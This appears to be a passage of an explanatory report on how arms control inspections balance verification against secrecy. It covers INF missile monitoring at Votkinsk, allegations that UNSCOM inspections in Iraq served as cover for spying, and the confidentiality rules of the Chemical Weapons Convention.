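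The argument over joint procedures was about who decided when the machine was ready. The Americans thought the signed memorandum settled this, but the Soviet side complained that some of the machine's technical features did not match the memorandum's description, according to the Los Angeles Times. The memorandum also gave the two sides three months after installation to finish testing the small detectors that would show whether the beam had strayed. The X-ray source was installed only in January, so on 1 March they still had weeks left. If the tests were incomplete, Soviet officials had a fair reason to wait, because those detectors were one of their main protections against the X-rays revealing too much.

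Procedure and secrecy were therefore hard to separate. The Soviet side had already signed a memorandum that set limits on the image, but in February it still lacked confidence that the machine and its operators would stay within those limits.

The refusal is poor evidence of cheating. Plant officials opened the first canister when the inspectors asked, which they would have been unlikely to do if it held a forbidden missile. The X-ray machine had also been missing for the first year and a half of monitoring, and the memorandum let a railcar leave unscanned if a breakdown took more than four hours to repair, unless the Soviet side had caused the breakdown. The American government eventually called the episode an "ambiguity", not a violation.

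Both sides had other reasons to hurry. In Washington, opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the machine's delay as proof that the agreement couldn't be verified. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries, and plant staff told the Americans, half joking, that the fines had reached $27,000. The fines may explain why the railcars left on 9 March instead of waiting for the experts, but not why the Soviet side refused the scan, since scanning the missile on 1 March would have let it leave at once.

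The dispute was much smaller than the earlier Soviet refusals to admit inspectors to missile sites. By 1990 Americans were measuring missiles at the factory gate. The two sides disagreed over X-raying one stage of one missile and over the tape that recorded the image, and they settled the dispute after a month of talks.

### Counting neutrons at the bases

At missile bases, inspectors could tell the missiles apart without X-rays. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-20 might stay behind in an SS-25 canister. Missiles at a base, unlike those leaving the factory, carried their nuclear warheads, which give off neutrons. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that inspectors could use neutron detectors outside the canister to find out whether it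 held one warhead or three.

The two sides first needed to know the normal detector readings for each type of missile. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each type. Under the memorandum, the inspectors picked two SS-20s and two SS-25s from nine canisters of each type. Soviet staff took readings in front of the inspectors at dozens of points below, above and beside each canister. The inspectors then chose one canister of each type and had it opened to confirm that it held the missile the Soviets had declared.

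The averaged SS-25 readings became the benchmark. At a later inspection, the team could choose up to ten points to measure below a canister and take up to four more readings along its top. If every reading was within 50% of the benchmark, both sides accepted that the missile was not a banned one. If any reading differed by more, Soviet staff had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at each base to be opened.

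The two sides limited what CargoScan revealed by blocking out most of the picture. For the neutron measurement, they instead chose a quantity that contained little detail, the number of fast neutrons that reached the detector at each point. The Soviets still gave away some information, because both governments kept the benchmark figures, which described the radiation from real Soviet warheads. The method also tested only for the pattern of one warhead and not for the missile itself. An SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might therefore have passed, although opening a canister at every base made that risky.

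The rules for the detectors dealt with distrust on both sides. The Americans brought three to the Soviet Union. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had thirty days to examine it for hidden functions, and the other two went into storage that neither side could open alone. Soviet experts could also partly dismantle the detectors they inspected, and the Americans could then test them for damage. The information barriers later designed for warheads would also need assurance that the equipment had no hidden functions and had not been damaged, which is much harder to give when the inspector is not allowed to see the reading.

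### What remains

Inspectors had the right to monitor the Votkinsk gate for thirteen years, until mid-2001. The START treaty on long-range weapons also provided for continuous monitoring of some facilities, and the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment.

US and Russian inspectors last visited each other's nuclear forces in 2020, when the pandemic halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals; neither country has had a right to inspect the other's forces since the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026; RFE/RL). Before it expired, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

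## Did United Nations inspections in Iraq serve as cover for spying?

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council would lift the oil embargo only if Iraq complied, and it set up a Special Commission, known as UNSCOM, to supervise the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq accepted these terms as part of the ceasefire. Unlike the superpowers, it had not negotiated its inspections as an equal, and it had no inspectors in the countries that wrote the rules.

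Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported two eavesdropping operations that gave the complaint some support. In one, UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, began intercepting Iraqi radio traffic in 1996, and the United States took over that work in 1998. In the other, according to the Washington Post, American intelligence agencies hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment without telling UNSCOM.

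### Borrowed eyes and borrowed staff

The Security Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons and UNSCOM to check the declaration. Iraq instead hid a great deal, including a biological weapons programme that UNSCOM did not uncover until 1995.

In July 1992 inspectors went to the agriculture ministry in Baghdad to look for an archive of weapons documents. Officials refused to let them in, so the inspectors parked around the building while the crowds outside grew. They left after someone tried to stab an inspector through a car window. When Iraq admitted a team weeks later, the inspectors found empty rooms. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who worked for UNSCOM from 1991 to 1998, described the episode in FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* and called it a watershed.

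UNSCOM needed intelligence to find hidden weapons, and the UN had no intelligence service. From August 1991 the US Air Force flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq on UNSCOM's behalf. UNSCOM chose the targets and Washington paid for the flights, but American analysts processed the film before passing on prints. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also ran an office in Bahrain, called Gateway, which briefed inspection teams on their way into Iraq. In Ritter and Sutterlin's *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998), an interview recorded before the newspaper disclosures, Ritter said Gateway also arranged for teams to be debriefed. The information went to the four governments, which analysed it and sent the results to UNSCOM. These governments were therefore learning, with UNSCOM's knowledge, what inspectors had seen well before anyone intercepted a radio signal.

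Governments also lent and paid most of the staff. The Pentagon paid Ritter's salary from July 1995, and he had to get his contract extended every six months. He said the most important posts went mainly to Americans and Britons because they had the best experts. The inspectors signed contracts promising not to reveal their findings to their governments, but some broke that promise. In Scoblic's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (1999), an interview published as he left the job, UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, said he was "perfectly aware" that members of his staff were reporting home. He said he was not talking about Americans. Ritter believed that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told their governments about Gateway and that those governments told Iraq.

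### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. TIME reported in January 1999 that he named the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization as the bodies in charge of hiding them. Both also guarded Saddam. UNSCOM wanted to listen to these units' communications as they moved weapons and documents ahead of an inspection.

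Ritter had already opened talks with Israeli military intelligence in 1994, and he now asked Israel for commercial radio scanners and recorders. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved what he called special collection missions. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and mapped the frequencies that the security units used. They picked up warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. The messages were in code and in Arabic, so UNSCOM had to send the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States. The results came back too late to help with the inspection in progress, but they showed inspectors how Iraq hid material.

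Ekeus soon had trouble getting those results. In September 1996 he gave the CIA director, John Deutch, a memo saying that UNSCOM had carried out three missions since January and "has been denied access to the data". Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in the Washington Post on 6 January.

The United States took over the operation in March 1998, for reasons that are still disputed. American officials said that Ekeus and Butler feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraqis found the scanners on them. TIME reported that British analysts were also tired of listening to thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence. These accounts may all be partly true, since a real danger to inspectors would also have given Washington a reason to take over.

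Small automatic devices hidden in ordinary objects replaced the scanners. TIME reported that American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM personnel to install them. The devices sent their intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. The United States let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the resulting intelligence. The NSA sent partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to examine the raw material at NSA headquarters.

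Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August 1998, UNSCOM had not received a single briefing from the new system. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had given secrets to Israel. UNSCOM could not settle the matter itself because Washington controlled all the data.

### Who admitted what

Two newspapers broke the story on 6 January 1999. Gellman reported that people close to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop in an effort to undermine the Iraqi government. Lynch (1999) described the same operation in the Boston Globe article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, citing American and UN sources.

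That day, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) said Annan had "no evidence of any kind", only rumours, and that Butler had categorically denied the charge to him. Annan's denial is hard to weigh because one of his advisers had told Gellman that Annan preferred to let the press report the matter rather than confront Washington, and another source said Annan's staff wanted Butler gone.

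Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had neither spied nor helped anyone else to spy. He told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed an intelligence operation over to the Americans. State Department spokesman James Rubin said the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this wording did not rule out an operation meant to find weapons that also produced intelligence Washington could use for other ends.

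Within a day, American officials confirmed to Lippman and Gellman that the operation existed and that the United States had taken control of it. They said Washington had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its weapons search and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. They said this material had been of little value.

Butler's denial is hard to reconcile with this. In his later interview he said he had approved some technical help from intelligence bodies, refused other proposals because they might compromise UNSCOM, and used less such help in 1998 than before. He may have seen the American takeover as help he had accepted for disarmament, while Ritter saw it as giving up control.

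### The same guards for the weapons and the regime

American officials defended the eavesdropping by pointing to the overlap that Coe and Vaynman describe between Saddam's guards and the people hiding the weapons. One official told Gellman that the two groups were "one and the same", and others said they used the same encrypted radio frequencies, so nobody could listen to one without hearing the other. Ritter, by then a fierce critic of the administration, agreed that Saddam's bodyguards hid the weapons. Ekeus said he had told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also yield information about Saddam.

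This is a good explanation of why the listeners heard so much about Saddam's security, but it does not explain why Washington kept that information. Ritter said that when his team ran the operation, it threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. But his team depended on foreign intelligence services to decode the recordings, so those services had already read what it threw away. To protect Iraq, someone would have had to separate the weapons traffic from the rest before any government received the recordings, and UNSCOM had no means of doing that.

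Iraq also had a particular reason for alarm. In June 1996, while the United States was encouraging a coup that relied on Special Republican Guard units, UNSCOM sent a team to inspect that force's sites. The team included nine men from the CIA's covert action branch. Ritter said they handled communications and logistics for UNSCOM, and that he had no direct evidence they did anything else. But Iraqi agents had infiltrated the plot months earlier, and one Iraqi told Ritter that the inspectors were being used to support it. An Iraqi officer who knew about the coup could reasonably have believed this, even if it was wrong.

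### The antennas in the camera relays

The more serious charge came on 2 March 1999, when Gellman (1999) reported a second channel of eavesdropping in the Washington Post. UNSCOM had placed video cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations across the country.

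According to Gellman, the Americans who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside them to pick up the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwave links send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, so they are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The Americans placed some relays near important points in the Iraqi military network.

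The argument about shared guards does not apply here, because the antennas picked up ordinary army communications. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, made the same distinction in 1999 between this operation and the one the administration had already confirmed. UNSCOM had not known about the antennas, which collected information unrelated to its mandate.

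An American official told Gellman that the United States wanted its own access to Iraqi communications because UNSCOM might not last. Officials had considered the damage to arms control if the operation were discovered, but judged that unlikely.

Gellman's evidence came from unnamed government employees and documents he did not publish, but his account includes details that someone could check. UNSCOM's director of operations, Colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who told UNSCOM little about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when U-2s flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and suggested to Tehran that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997 but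 got no explanation.

Most of this reached the public through Gellman's sources, so it is not independent confirmation. Ritter came closer to providing that when he told FRONTLINE that he had once come across activity in Iraq that he took for American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's name. He did not think Ekeus knew about it. He wrote a memo to Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into it. Ritter would not say whether this was the operation Gellman described, and he accepted that he might have been mistaken.

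Ekeus did not believe the report. He said the relay stations stood in the open in Iraqi hands, and that Iraqi counter-intelligence was always taking them apart and would have noticed anything odd. His objection is reasonable, but hiding listening devices in ordinary equipment was part of the CIA's and NSA's work. Letting the host examine the equipment, as with the INF neutron detectors, protects the host only if its experts can recognise what the other side has hidden.

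Gellman reported that the CIA had told Duelfer about the antennas so that UNSCOM staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing about the matter, but Gellman quoted Butler as saying privately that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true. In the interview published later that year, Butler said others had credibly argued that the Americans might have added an extra circuit, and that he could not know what people had done behind his back.

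On 7 January a senior American official told reporters that no American on a UN team was there as an agent of the United States, but in March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a categorical denial. Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the story, and added that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements were voluntary. The government did not confirm the story, but it is probably true, given its detail and the sudden reluctance to deny it.

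### Did the intercepts guide the bombs?

American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998, immediately after UNSCOM withdrew its staff. They hit the Special Security Organization, the headquarters of the Republican Guard and of Iraqi intelligence, and the home of the man who ran both Saddam's personal security and the concealment effort. UNSCOM had been studying all of these targets. Lynch wrote the following January that it was still unclear whether the intercepts had helped select them.

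The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, went further, relaying an American report that cruise missiles had struck some targets chosen from data the operation had collected. The report cited US and UN officials. American officials admitted to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, but one said the information "helped us only moderately".

The list of targets does not settle the question, because the United States would have known about such prominent organisations without UNSCOM and was watching them with satellites and other sources. The officials' concession to TIME suggests that the intercepts contributed something, but it is still unknown how much, or whether any building would have escaped bombing without them. The answer hardly mattered to Iraq, which had let in inspectors whose work produced information useful to the air forces that bombed it.

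### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

Iraq had stopped weapons inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring of its factories at the end of October, months before the newspapers published the disclosures, so the disclosures did not drive the inspectors out. But they made it much harder for the inspectors to return. Russia and China were already calling for Butler's replacement, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said in early 1999 that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term and left on 30 June.

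Butler and Ritter disagreed about why UNSCOM ended. Butler blamed Iraq's deceit and a Security Council that had lost the will to enforce its orders, and he thought Iraq and its friends had exploited the spying story. Ritter pointed out that Iraq had behaved the same way for seven years while UNSCOM survived. He blamed Washington, which had said it would keep sanctions on Iraq until Saddam fell, whatever he did about his weapons, and Butler, for letting the Americans make the decisions. The Council was divided over sanctions before the spying reports appeared, so the reports probably strengthened a case that UNSCOM's opponents were already making.

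In early 1999 the Council asked a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, how inspections could resume. Most of the panel's members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. The report attached to Amorim's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* found that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and had overseen or certified the removal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Important gaps remained, especially in biological weapons.

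The panel also recommended changes that addressed the spying charges without mentioning them. It said the UN should employ inspectors directly wherever it could, set specifications for monitoring equipment, choose and buy new technology independently, and have qualified people maintain it. Governments could still supply intelligence, but the relationship should be "one-way only", except for discussion needed to clarify what they had sent. That rule would have made it very hard to justify an arrangement like Ekeus's, in which inspectors collected recordings and handed them to national agencies.

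In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Its first head was Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had run the IAEA. The Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) put most of the staff on UN salaries, so Article 100 of the UN Charter barred them from seeking or taking instructions from any government. Extra experts for particular inspections would also get UN contracts, and UNMOVIC would accept staff paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. A College of Commissioners would advise him on important policy decisions.

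These reforms dealt with the easier part of the problem. An inspector on a UN salary has no employer at home to report to, but he may still feel loyal to his country. When Ritter found what he suspected was an American operation, he told the American deputy instead of the Swedish chairman, explaining, "I'm American, above all else."

The changes also had drawbacks. UNSCOM had recruited photo interpreters from intelligence agencies because it could not find people with experience of U-2 film anywhere else. Governments that get nothing in return may share less intelligence, though the panel hoped that better protection of sources would encourage them to share. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, and the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. Four months was too short to show whether the new rules could have restored Iraq's trust.

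### Iran's charges against the IAEA

Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA since June 2025. On 12 June that year the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to account for its nuclear material, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials said the agency's reporting had given Israel a pretext. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that the report contained nothing new and that nobody could believe it had caused the war. Iranian news agencies also claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists.

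Iran's parliament voted that month to suspend cooperation, and the agency withdrew its inspectors in early July. They visited some undamaged facilities later in 2025, but not the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

The evidence for the claim about the scientists is much weaker than the evidence against the United States in Iraq, where American officials confirmed one of the two operations. Iran controls the documents, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. The complaint about the pretext is harder to answer with better rules on staffing or intelligence, because it concerns a report that the agency exists to write.

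## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention protect company and military secrets?

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, while UNSCOM was still working in Iraq. It bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy any they hold, and assigns inspections to a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, accept inspections on their territory.

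Many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. Inspectors who visited only arsenals would miss weapons made in a commercial plant. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly according to how useful they are in war and in commerce. It also covers large plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists, because those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

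The rules in the table come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide by the UK National Authority, the office that escorts inspectors in Britain. The figures come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

| Type of site | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents with almost no civilian use | 24 hours | no limit | 28 | 11 |
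| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

Nearly all of these sites are civilian businesses, whose owners risked losing trade secrets even though they had no weapons to declare. From the late 1980s, while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the treaty, governments ran trial inspections at working chemical plants to find out what inspectors needed to see and what else they would learn. Companies had good reason to help, because inspectors were probably coming anyway and the people who ran the plants knew best which valve or invoice would interest a competitor. Britain also rehearsed short-notice inspections at its own military sites, and that experience helped shape the rules on access.

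### The Confidentiality Annex

The convention has a separate annex on secrets, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which covers military sites as well as companies. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its Director-General is responsible for protecting what it receives. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could do harm.

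The OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Its officials choose a level based on how much disclosure could harm a state or a company and how much it could benefit others, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008). Eight states have declared stocks of chemical weapons, and one of them asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected. The OPCW's annual report still calls it "a State Party", although inspectors have verified the destruction of everything it declared.

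OPCW staff may see confidential information only on a need-to-know basis, and their job descriptions specify what they may see. As far as possible, files do not directly identify the plant they describe, and the most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. But the convention's confidentiality annex also gives every member access to other members' declarations, because governments need some data to judge compliance for themselves. Foreign governments can therefore learn about a company's declared activities, and they must protect the information at the level the OPCW has set.

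OPCW inspectors may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own, even after they leave the job. They sign secrecy agreements that last during their employment and for five years afterward. They may not record information unrelated to the treaty. The OPCW employs its inspectors full-time, whereas many UNSCOM inspectors, who had also promised secrecy, were paid by governments. A host government can also reject an individual inspector in advance.

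If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A commission appointed by the member states considers disputes between a state and the OPCW. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula through one could not expect compensation from it.

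Little information about breaches is public. The OPCW counted 10 incidents in 2024 in which member states mishandled confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and credited the fall to training. Those figures do not show whether any company lost a secret. The best-known leak by insiders concerned the OPCW's inquiry into a suspected chemical attack at Douma, Syria. In February 2020, investigators found that two former OPCW officials had violated their secrecy obligations. The leak exposed an argument inside the organisation and did not involve a plant's trade secrets.

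The OPCW's confidential files also attract outsiders. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers, whom they accused of trying to break into the organisation's wireless network from a nearby car park. In 2024 the OPCW was still recording a high volume of cyberattacks, many aimed at particular staff members.

### A routine inspection

When the OPCW picks a British plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical to inspect, the UK National Authority telephones the company as soon as it hears, at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. Usually two to four inspectors fly in. At the airport, British officials open the inspectors' written instructions, check their passports and compare their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with an approved list.

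A manager then spends up to three hours briefing the inspectors, who know little about the plant beforehand. They get a lockable room, which they seal whenever they leave it. After a tour, they propose which areas to inspect. These usually include the production plant and its control room, the laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, fire station and first-aid room. The British guide advises companies to be ready to show their detectors, air filters and emergency medicines. These are useful evidence because a plant making nerve agent would need unusual protection for its workers.

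The inspectors next go through three years of records to see whether any of the listed chemical has gone missing. The calculation is called a mass balance:

*opening stock + amount made + amount bought = amount used + amount sold + losses + closing stock*

If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical, made 40 and bought 10, it had 55 tonnes to account for. If it used 38, sold 12 and lost 1 as waste, 4 should remain. If the tanks held only 2, the inspectors would want to know where the other 2 had gone. To do this sum they need sales invoices, import papers and production logs, but a competitor could use the same records to learn who the customers are and how efficiently the plant runs.

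A company can protect anything that isn't relevant to the treaty. It may clear papers from desks, cover unrelated equipment, log off computers and limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive room. The UK National Authority advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions. The company still has to show that it is complying. In Britain it can face prosecution if it doesn't keep adequate records or give inspectors enough access.

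Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report containing only facts relevant to compliance. The company and the British officials review the draft and can ask for changes if it contains sensitive business information. Officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and aren't taking any documents without the company's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

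If inspectors cannot complete the mass balance, or cannot get into enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, they record an "uncertainty", which every member state will notice. They recorded none in their 200 inspections in 2024. Eleven of those inspections raised issues needing further attention, and 108 led to requests for better information in the declarations.

### Searching only for listed chemicals

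Inspectors sometimes take samples, which can reveal far more than a tour. The standard instrument sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and each compound emerges after a characteristic time. The instrument then breaks up each compound's molecules and records the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern that helps to identify the compound. An analyst with the full results can work out what else is in the mixture, including ingredients the company has never disclosed.

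American officials considered the risk to company and military secrets a serious obstacle to joining the treaty, according to NIST, the US government's measurement institute. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* reports that the commission preparing for the OPCW's work required equipment that would identify relevant chemicals while suppressing "the indication and recording" of anything else.

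In 1995 Steve Stein, a scientist at NIST, began developing a program, now called AMDIS, that limits what inspectors learn from a chemical sample. It separates the signals of the compounds in the sample, compares each one with a library of chemical agents and their ingredients, and reports only those that match. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, explains that a compound counts as identified when its match score is above 80%, and that the result shows only the compound the inspectors are looking for. The inspectors' equipment can detect listed chemicals at a few parts per million but cannot measure how much is there, so it reveals little about the recipe.

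This is an information barrier. At Votkinsk, the two sides protected the missile's design by keeping most of it out of the X-ray image, whereas the chemical instrument analyzes the whole sample and its software withholds whatever is not on the list. This works well partly because the substance a company wants to keep secret is usually not the one that would show a violation. A company can let inspectors look for nerve agent without revealing the formula of its weedkiller, but an inspector confirming a warhead has to measure the object whose design is secret.

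Both sides can also test the equipment. A company can install AMDIS and the OPCW's library on its own instrument and analyse a sample before the inspectors do. The inspectors analyse a test mixture of known compounds at the beginning and end of the day to check that the instrument is working properly. Company staff normally draw the samples while the inspectors watch. One weak point is that the instrument stores the complete data file on a computer before AMDIS processes it, so the barrier also depends on erasing the hard drives.

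A library search cannot find a chemical that is missing from the library. Blum and Mamidanna, two OPCW chemists, point out in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) that a single entry in Schedule 2 covers an unlimited number of chemicals, and that the organisation's tests for outside laboratories often include substances found in no database. Good laboratories can still identify these substances, but they need the full data and more advanced instruments. The OPCW laboratory acknowledges in its information sheet *Sampling and Analysis* that the restricted mode some companies require may keep analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample.

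The search can also produce false matches. Mallard (2008), in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, found that some harmless chemicals produce patterns similar to those of Schedule 1 agents. Also comparing the time each compound takes to pass through the gas chromatograph removed every false match he found in the largest group, the family that includes sarin. There was too little timing data to guarantee the same for the family that includes VX. A false match could be disastrous for an innocent company, which might then prefer to show the inspectors more of its data.

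### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared, but a member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspectors may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

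In exchange for such broad access, the host may limit what inspectors see under a procedure called managed access. It may shroud items or reroute inspectors, but it must still satisfy their concern. It can use the same measures a company can use in a routine inspection, and it can restrict the analysis of samples to listed chemicals. If it withholds full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

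One technique, random selective access, lets inspectors choose a few buildings to enter out of many. Suppose a base has 20 similar bunkers and the inspectors may enter any five. If four bunkers hold banned shells, the inspectors have about a 72% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance falls to 25%, so the method works best against a large stockpile. The host exposes a quarter of its bunkers but does not know in advance which ones, so it cannot reliably hide the shells by moving them from one bunker to another.

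Nobody knows whether managed access would work well in a real dispute, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. States have only practised them, sometimes with the OPCW, which again recorded no request in 2024. In March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), members were discussing alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war under the treaty article that also provides for challenge inspections. The Director-General had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act alone.

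Governments' reluctance to demand inspections probably has more to do with politics than with the access rules. A government that demands one may have to reveal its own intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the other country to demand an inspection in return.

### What national laws allow

The convention allows a host country to take account of its constitution when it grants access. Under the American law implementing the treaty, officials need a warrant if a site's owner refuses to let inspectors in. The law also lets the President refuse an inspection that he thinks threatens national security. The treaty gives members no such right, and if other governments claimed the same power, it would be easiest for them to keep inspectors out of their most sensitive sites.

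The American law also forbids sending samples from US sites to laboratories abroad. Inspectors normally analyse samples at the plant, but if the result is unclear, at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must examine the sample. In 2006 the United States had two such laboratories, one run by the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory. Inspectors with doubts about an American sample would therefore have had to rely on the US government's own laboratories. The ban may reassure American companies, but the United States would be unlikely to accept the same restriction from Russia.

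Other countries also worried about samples. In a paper for the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the OPCW reported that members still had not agreed, "despite intense negotiation", on how to keep samples confidential once they left a site.

### Has confidentiality weakened detection?

At declared plants, the confidentiality rules seem to have done limited harm to verification. Inspectors can still see the records they need for a mass balance, which is the main check on whether a plant has diverted its chemicals. The rules weaken sampling more, because a search restricted to listed chemicals does not look for dangerous substances that are on no list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with one such substance, epibatidine, a toxin that laboratories have been able to synthesise since the 1990s. Using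 it to kill violates the treaty, but a restricted plant search would not look for it.

Investigators of a reported use of a chemical weapon do not have to restrict their analysis to listed chemicals. The restriction therefore matters most before an attack, when inspectors might still find the production line.

Inspectors also take few samples. They took them in 11 industry inspections in 2015, in none in 2021 or 2022, and in six of the 200 inspections in 2024. The low number of inspections is a further weakness. There were 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the pandemic, and still only 200 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a plant in the table's last row could expect a visit about once every 32 years. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241.

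The most serious known failure was in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013 and gave a false account of its chemical weapons. OPCW experts questioned the declaration for years, and the government gradually admitted to another production facility, four research sites and work on six more warfare agents. By March 2026, more than a year after the government fell, 19 of the experts' 26 questions were still open, and over 100 places might have been involved in the programme.

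At Syria's main weapons research centre, inspectors had a special right to enter every room and take samples. They detected a Schedule 2 chemical there in 2018, and in 2024 they still had no satisfactory explanation for it. Company confidentiality had little to do with this, since the inspectors had the evidence but could not make the government explain it.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefit of having so many countries in the treaty. NIST calls its software vital to satisfying American requirements for joining. NIST has an obvious interest in saying so, but the ban on sending samples abroad suggests that the concern about secrets was real. If the treaty had protected secrets less, inspectors might have had better access, but in fewer countries. The later attempt to inspect biological facilities ended with no inspections at all.

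## Why did secrecy help to sink the 2001 protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention?

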